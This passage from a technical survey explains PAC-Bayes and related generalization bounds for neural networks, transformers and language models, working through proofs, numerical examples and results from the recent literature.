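PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends the weights to any class of predictors. The prior $P$ is a probability distribution over predictors, fixed before the data arrive. The posterior $Q$ is another distribution over predictors, and it may depend on the data in any way. Despite the names, $P$ need not express anyone's beliefs, and $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

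$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\Big].$$

It is 0 when $Q = P$ and infinite when $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability 0 under $P$. For continuous distributions, the ratio uses densities instead of probabilities.

Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, start from the standard version by David McAllester and Andreas Maurer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

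$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. For any function $\phi$ of a predictor, the average of $\phi$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim P}[e^{\phi(h)}]$. Choose $\phi(h)=2n(R(h)-\hat R_S(h))^2$.
2. For one fixed predictor and independent examples, $e^{\phi(h)}$ averages at most $2\sqrt n$ over samples. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the average of $e^{\phi(h)}$ under $P$ has the same limit. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds $2\sqrt n/\delta$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples.
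3. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. On all other samples, $2n$ times the squared average gap is therefore at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$.

The posterior $Q$ appears only in the first step of the proof, which holds for every $Q$ and every sample. We can therefore choose $Q$ by learning the representation and the head together from the same data. The proof uses independence only in the second step, and only for one fixed predictor.

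For neural networks, the usual choice is to add Gaussian noise to the weights. If $P$ is centred on the initial weights $w_0$, $Q$ is centred on the learned weights $w$, and both have standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate, the divergence is $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2s^2)$, which does not include the number of weights. If the weights moved a distance of 10 during training on 50,000 examples, the margin is 0.22 for $s=0.1$ and 2.2 for $s=0.01$. The bound is therefore useful only if the network stays accurate when noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 is added to each weight. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy searched for noise distributions that networks tolerate well. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained error bounds of roughly 0.16 to 0.22 for noisy networks with test errors of about 0.03.

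### Pointwise dimension

The PAC-Bayes bound limits the average gap of a randomly drawn predictor. To cover a single learned predictor $h$, let $B(h,\varepsilon)$ be the ball of predictors whose loss differs from that of $h$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every example. Let $Q$ be the prior restricted to this ball. Inside the ball, $Q$ is $1/P(B(h,\varepsilon))$ times as large as $P$, so the divergence is the logarithm of that ratio. The gap of $h$ differs from the average gap in the ball by at most $2\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor $h$ and every $\varepsilon$ therefore satisfy

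$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(B(h,\varepsilon))}+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Li and Xu call $\ln(1/P(B(h,\varepsilon)))$ the pointwise dimension of $h$ at scale $\varepsilon$. Their own theorem measures the distance between predictors by average differences in loss, over the sample and over the population. More predictors then count as close to $h$, which makes the ball $B(h,\varepsilon)$ larger and the dimension smaller. However, the theorem contains an unspecified constant.

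A prior $P$ that is uniform over the $N$ members of an $\varepsilon$-cover recovers the covering-number bound. Every predictor lies within $\varepsilon$ of some member, so the ball around it has prior mass at least $1/N$ and its pointwise dimension is at most $\ln N$. Substituting $\ln N$ into the bound above gives the one-scale covering bound, except that $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$.

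Other priors can give much smaller margins for some predictors. For the class with 1,000 parameters, the one-scale bound gave 0.065 at a million examples. Another prior puts half its mass on a cover of the predictors that use only the first 50 parameters and set the others to zero, and half on a cover of the whole class. A learned predictor that is sparse in this way has a pointwise dimension of 401 instead of 8,006 and a margin of 0.016, while all other predictors keep a margin of 0.065. The data can also determine which 50 parameters to use if the prior gives equal weight to every choice of 50 from the 1,000. There are about $10^{85}$ such choices, but allowing all of them adds only 196 to the dimension and raises the margin to 0.019.

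No prior can improve on the covering number for every predictor at once. Let $M$ be the size of a largest set of predictors that are all more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them do not overlap, so at least one ball has prior mass at most $1/M$. Every predictor is within $2\varepsilon$ of the set, since otherwise we could add it, so $M$ is at least the covering number at scale $2\varepsilon$. A good prior concentrates its mass near the predictors that training is likely to return, so other predictors get a larger margin.

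Li and Xu also prove a version that sums over many scales, as Dudley's integral does. If the pointwise dimension grows like $d/\varepsilon^2$, this version improves the rate from $(d/n)^{1/4}$ to $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms. Since their bounds hold for all predictors simultaneously, training can minimize the empirical risk plus the margin. The resulting predictor's risk exceeds that of any fixed competitor $h^*$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{(d(h^*)+\ln(2/\delta))/n}$, where $d(h^*)$ is the competitor's complexity. A uniform bound would have the complexity of the whole class in place of $d(h^*)$.

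### Counting the directions that learned features occupy

Estimating the mass of a ball by drawing networks from the prior is infeasible, because when the dimension is $d$, it takes about $e^d$ draws to land in the ball once. Li and Xu therefore calculate a bound on the dimension for fully connected networks.

The difference between the outputs of two networks can be written as a sum with one term per layer. In each term, only that layer's weights change, and the features entering the layer are those of the learned network. This sum is exact, unlike an approximation that treats the network as linear near its initial weights. Let $F_{l-1}$ be the matrix of features entering layer $l$, with one column per training example. Changing the weights from $W_l$ to $W'_l$ affects the outputs on the sample only through $(W'_l-W_l)F_{l-1}$. If the features span only $r$ dimensions, changing the weights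 along the other directions has no effect on these outputs.

A layer with $d_{l-1}$ inputs and $d_l$ outputs has $d_l$ rows of weights, and only $r$ numbers per row matter. But the prior cannot contain the $r$ directions, because they depend on the data. Li and Xu's prior first draws a number of directions, then a random subspace with that many dimensions, and then weights within it. Choosing the subspace adds about $d_{l-1}r$ to the dimension. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap is then at most

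$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^L(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l}.$$

Here $r_l$ is the effective rank of the features that enter layer $l$, meaning the number of directions in which they are strong enough to affect the output noticeably at the chosen scale. The threshold for counting a direction depends on the size of the weights and on how much the later layers amplify a change. For features that occupy a few directions, this amplification enters only through a logarithm. Multiplying it by 1,000 adds at most about 6.9 per occupied direction, whereas norm-based bounds grow by a factor of 1,000.

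For one layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and a million examples, an effective rank of 5 gives $\sqrt{1{,}024\times5/1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.07$. Full rank gives 0.72, which is worse than the $\sqrt{262{,}144/1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.51$ obtained by counting the layer's 262,144 weights. The formula improves on counting weights only when the effective rank is below 256, and it never does so for a head with a single output.

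Li and Xu trained networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the full sum, including its logarithms. They call this sum the Riemannian dimension. The last column below is the square root of this dimension divided by the number of training examples.

| Network | Parameters | Measured gap | Riemannian dimension | Square root of dimension over $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 (MNIST) | 6.0 million | 0.021 | 64 million | 33 |
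| Fully connected, width 4,096 (MNIST) | 115 million | 0.021 | 48 million | 28 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 0.27 million | 0.075 | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 1.7 million | 0.058 | 2.6 million | 7 |

All of these values are far above 1, so the bounds are vacuous. The dimension mostly falls as the networks grow, while parameter counts and VC dimensions rise. It is about a fiftieth of what counting 32-bit parameter settings gives for the widest fully connected network, but larger than that count for ResNet-20. In the widest network, the features entering the last layers occupied only 12 to 15 of 4,096 directions, but those entering the second layer occupied all 2,048. The dimension also fell by orders of magnitude during training with stochastic gradient descent, after a brief initial phase.

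The evidence that the theorem explains generalization is mixed. The gap shrank roughly along with the dimension among the ResNets but showed no clear trend among the fully connected networks. The theorem covers only fully connected networks, not ResNets. The calculations also use a product of weight norms in place of the true amplification, and Li and Xu note that this gives a certified bound only if the product is large enough for all the relevant nearby networks.

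The theorem that holds without further conditions uses the features of new inputs as well as those of the training inputs, so nobody can compute its bound from the sample alone. To replace it with one that uses only the training features, Li and Xu need two properties:

- Along the directions that the training features occupy, the features of new inputs are stronger by at most a constant factor.
- Along all other directions, the features of new inputs are too weak to count at the chosen scale.

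Both must hold at every layer, at every scale and for every allowed setting of the weights. When there are fewer examples than input coordinates, the condition can fail at the first layer, because new inputs may vary in directions that the training inputs do not. Li and Xu leave open whether the condition follows from milder assumptions about how often features take extreme values. They mention sample splitting as another possible route.

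### Bounds for an algorithm or for the set it returns

Two other approaches use more information than a class bound but do not give each predictor its own margin. *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (Sachs, van Erven and colleagues, 2023) restricts the class to the predictors that one algorithm could return. It takes a sample $S$ and a ghost sample $S'$, each with $n$ examples, and forms every mixture that uses the example from either $S$ or $S'$ at each position. Running the algorithm on these $2^n$ mixtures gives a finite set of predictors. Exchanging a training example with its ghost leaves this set unchanged, so the exchange step in the standard proof, which can fail for sets that depend only on $S$, is valid here. The expected gap of the learned predictor is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the set.

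For the algorithm that assigns the more common birthday parity to every student ID, the set has at most two members. With 10,000 students, its complexity is 0.004, compared with 1/2 for the class of all tables, so the expected gap is at most 0.008. The bound that holds with high probability is weaker, at 0.070 in this example, because it uses four times the complexity for the worst possible pair of samples and has a larger confidence term. The union bound over the two tables gives 0.014.

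For the feature selector with 100 examples and 10,000 random bits, the bound on the expected gap is close to 0.38, as in the ordinary theorem. As with Foster and colleagues' pooled samples, the selector chooses almost every bit on some mixture, so the set of outputs contains most of the 10,000 bits. For a neural network, training on all $2^n$ mixtures is infeasible. Sachs and colleagues instead bound the complexity by covering the set of outputs, which gives, for example, a short proof of a known bound for stochastic gradient descent on certain convex losses.

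Dupuis and colleagues extend PAC-Bayes theory from single predictors to sets of predictors. The prior $\pi$ and the posterior $\rho_S$ are now distributions over sets, and training returns one random set $\mathcal W$, such as all the versions of a network during a run. For losses between 0 and 1 and any fixed $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the training run, the largest gap in $\mathcal W$ is at most

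$$2\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal W)+\frac1\lambda\Big(\ln\frac{\rho_S(\mathcal W)}{\pi(\mathcal W)}+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)+\frac{9\lambda}{8n}.$$

The logarithm of the ratio is the information term, which measures how much more likely the set $\mathcal W$ is after training on this sample than under the prior. It corrects for the selection, which the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal W$ does not account for. For the feature selector, $\mathcal W$ contains one bit and has complexity 0, while the information term under a uniform prior is $\ln 10{,}000\approx9.2$. The resulting bound is valid, but its constants are worse than those of the union bound. With the best $\lambda$, its margin is 0.74, three times that of the union bound.

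The information term is infinite for a deterministic algorithm with real-valued weights, because a spread-out prior gives any particular outcome probability zero. Adding noise during training makes it finite. Suppose each training step subtracts $\eta$ times a gradient $g$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance $2\eta/\beta$ to every weight. If the prior is the same random walk without gradients, each step adds $\beta\eta\|g\|^2/4$ to the divergence. With 50,000 examples, 5,000 steps, $\eta=0.001$, $\beta=100$ and gradients of length at most 1, the divergence is at most 125. One of the bounds of Dupuis and colleagues then limits the expected largest gap over the whole run to 0.15. But by the end of the run, the noise moves each weight by about 0.3, which would ruin the accuracy of most networks. Raising $\beta$ to 10,000 reduces the movement to 0.03 but makes the bound vacuous.

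### Recent values for networks and transformers

Bounds below 1 exist for wide networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure how far training moves each hidden unit. For a network with one output, let $w_j$ be the incoming weights of unit $j$, $w^{(0)}_j$ their initial values and $v_j$ the unit's outgoing weight. Their complexity measure is

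$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w^{(0)}_j\|.$$

Earlier bounds multiplied the total size of the outgoing weights by the total distance moved. If only one of 10,000 units moves and all outgoing weights have equal size, $\kappa$ is 100 times smaller than that product. A second term in the bound depends on the hidden units' outputs at the initial weights and does not grow with the width under a standard initialization.

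Lei and Xie trained such networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 (13,007 images) and airplanes from automobiles (10,000 images). The widest digit network had 262,144 hidden units and about 268 million incoming weights, or about 20,000 per image. They report bounds below 1 even for highly overparameterized networks. These are easy two-class tasks, and a bound just below 1 is still far from the actual gap. The result still shows that a large number of weights does not by itself make a Rademacher bound vacuous.

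*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) uses the singular values $\sigma_i$ of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along different directions. Its complexity measure is $\sum_i\sigma_i^p$ for an exponent $p$ between 0 and 2, which equals the rank of the matrix at $p=0$ and the sum of its squared entries at $p=2$. To cover a matrix, the proof splits it at a singular value threshold. The part with large singular values has low rank, and the remainder has small entries overall, so each part has a small cover. A union bound over a grid of exponents then lets $p$ be chosen separately for each matrix after training.

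At $p=0$, the main term of the bound is $\sqrt{N\sum r/n}$ up to logarithms, where $N$ is the width of the transformer and the sum runs over the ranks $r$ of all its matrices. The bound no longer contains the layer-to-layer amplification that grows exponentially with depth in earlier norm-based bounds. With 12 layers, three matrices of rank 64 per layer and $N=768$, it still takes about $n=1.8$ million examples to bring the term below 1.

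Sakai and Imaizumi computed the main factor for published BERT language models of different sizes. This factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the corresponding factor in an earlier norm-based bound. The best exponent was 0 for every matrix, so the experiment does not show any benefit from intermediate exponents. They compared only growth rates and expect the actual bounds to be vacuous.

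The strongest numerical results for deep networks come from compression and held-out data. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained networks in a small random subspace of the weights, compressed the result and used a prior that favours networks with short descriptions. Their bound on the CIFAR-10 error was about 58%, and it fell to about 17% when they used part of the training data to choose the prior, a form of sample splitting.

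### Which of these bounds survive dependent data

The PAC-Bayes proof needs independence only in the step that bounds the average of $e^{\phi(h)}$ for one fixed predictor $h$. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2010) replaces this step with a colouring argument for terms that share data points. For $m$ terms with fractional chromatic number $\chi$, the bound has the same form as before with $m/\chi$ in place of $n$, apart from a small change in the logarithm. For the hospital that ranks 100 sick people above 9,900 healthy ones, $m/\chi$ is 100, and a posterior with a divergence of 5 gets a margin of 0.25.

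When the dependence in a sequence fades, the PAC-Bayes bound can be applied to spaced examples. On the 833 spaced reviews from the earlier example, a posterior with a divergence of 20 from the prior has a margin of 0.13, compared with 0.012 for 100,000 independent reviews. The bound for a ball around one predictor is a special case, so it carries over in the same way.

Other methods are harder to extend to dependent data. Sachs and colleagues swap single examples with ghost examples, which requires the examples to be independent. The multi-scale theorem behind Li and Xu's network bound also uses a ghost sample. Both arguments would need independent blocks in place of single examples, and Li and Xu's feature condition would then have to hold for an effective sample of blocks.

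The tokens (words or word pieces) within a language model's training document depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) handles this dependence by bounding the average conditional risk, which is the expected loss on each token given the preceding text, averaged over tokens. For a fixed model, the difference between the actual and expected loss on a token has mean zero given any preceding text, so Azuma's inequality gives the same exponential bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent examples. A union bound that puts more weight on models with shorter compressed descriptions extends the result to the trained model.

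Counting tokens instead of documents as the units can make the bound much tighter. A model with seven billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes 28 billion bits to describe, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 19 billion. With two trillion training tokens and a loss between 0 and 1, the margin is roughly 0.07. If documents of 1,000 tokens are the independent units, the margin is roughly 2.2, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed versions of models as large as LLaMA2-70B. The guarantee covers next-token predictions after the contexts in the training text and does not directly limit the loss on new documents.

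Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, do bound the loss on new text. They assume $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens, in which each token depends on at most $\rho$ previous ones. The bound uses the mutual information $I(S;W)$ between the sample and the learned model, which equals the average KL divergence from the best possible prior. If the model's outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the vocabulary has $d$ tokens, the expected gap is at most

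$$\big(2B(1+2\rho)+\ln d\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,I(S;W)}{2NT}}.$$

The quantity $\tau$ grows with the mixing time. The factor $1+2\rho$ arises because changing one token affects the prediction of that token and the contexts used to predict up to $\rho$ later tokens. Kavian and colleagues remove this factor by measuring how fast the whole context becomes independent of its past, instead of how fast a single token does. Suppose $B=10$, $\rho=1{,}000$ and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Even if the tokens were independent, a context would still contain some of its original text for 1,000 steps, so the mixing quantity rises from 4 to 4,000. The refined bound is still about 41 times smaller.

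Mutual information is an average over samples, so this bound has one value for each pair of algorithm and data source, rather than one for each learned model. It can also be infinite for deterministic training. A second version uses only the information needed to describe the model closely enough that its gap changes by at most $\varepsilon$, which serves the same purpose as the ball in Li and Xu's work. In experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, longer contexts lowered the training loss more than the test loss, and the resulting increase in the gap agrees with the direction of the bound.

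### Limits, and where a uniform bound is better

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that when the model is overparameterized, no bound that uses only the sample and the learned predictor can be tight for every algorithm and every data source. Seldin's tables show why. Suppose a sample covers $n$ of the $2n$ students, and an algorithm returns a table that fits it perfectly. The table could be right about every student, with risk 0, or wrong about every student outside the sample, with risk 1/2. The sample and the table are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these two gives the same value in both and is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

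Letting the bound depend on the algorithm as well only partly solves the problem. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of data source well, no bound can be tight for it on every source. The theorem allows valid bounds that are loose on some sources, and a bound can still be tight under further assumptions about the data. In the PAC-Bayes bound, these assumptions enter through the prior. A prior that favours smooth or compressible predictors gives small margins only if training on real data produces such predictors.

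In Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, the ball bound is nearly vacuous, like other PAC-Bayes bounds.

A uniform bound is often better for small or simple classes. With a million equally weighted candidates and 10,000 reviews, the union bound gives 0.029 and the PAC-Bayes bound gives 0.033. When the hypothesis set is fixed in advance, the optimized random-set bound of Dupuis and colleagues has a confidence term about twice as large as the standard Rademacher theorem's. With 10,000 reviews and a linear head on 100 features with an effective rank of 5, Li and Xu's formula gives 0.22, while the direct Rademacher calculation gives 0.01.

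Uniform bounds are also useful before training. A team deciding how many reviews to label needs a margin that does not depend on the outcome of training. Similarly, a team that publishes a representation needs a guarantee for every head that someone might later train on it.
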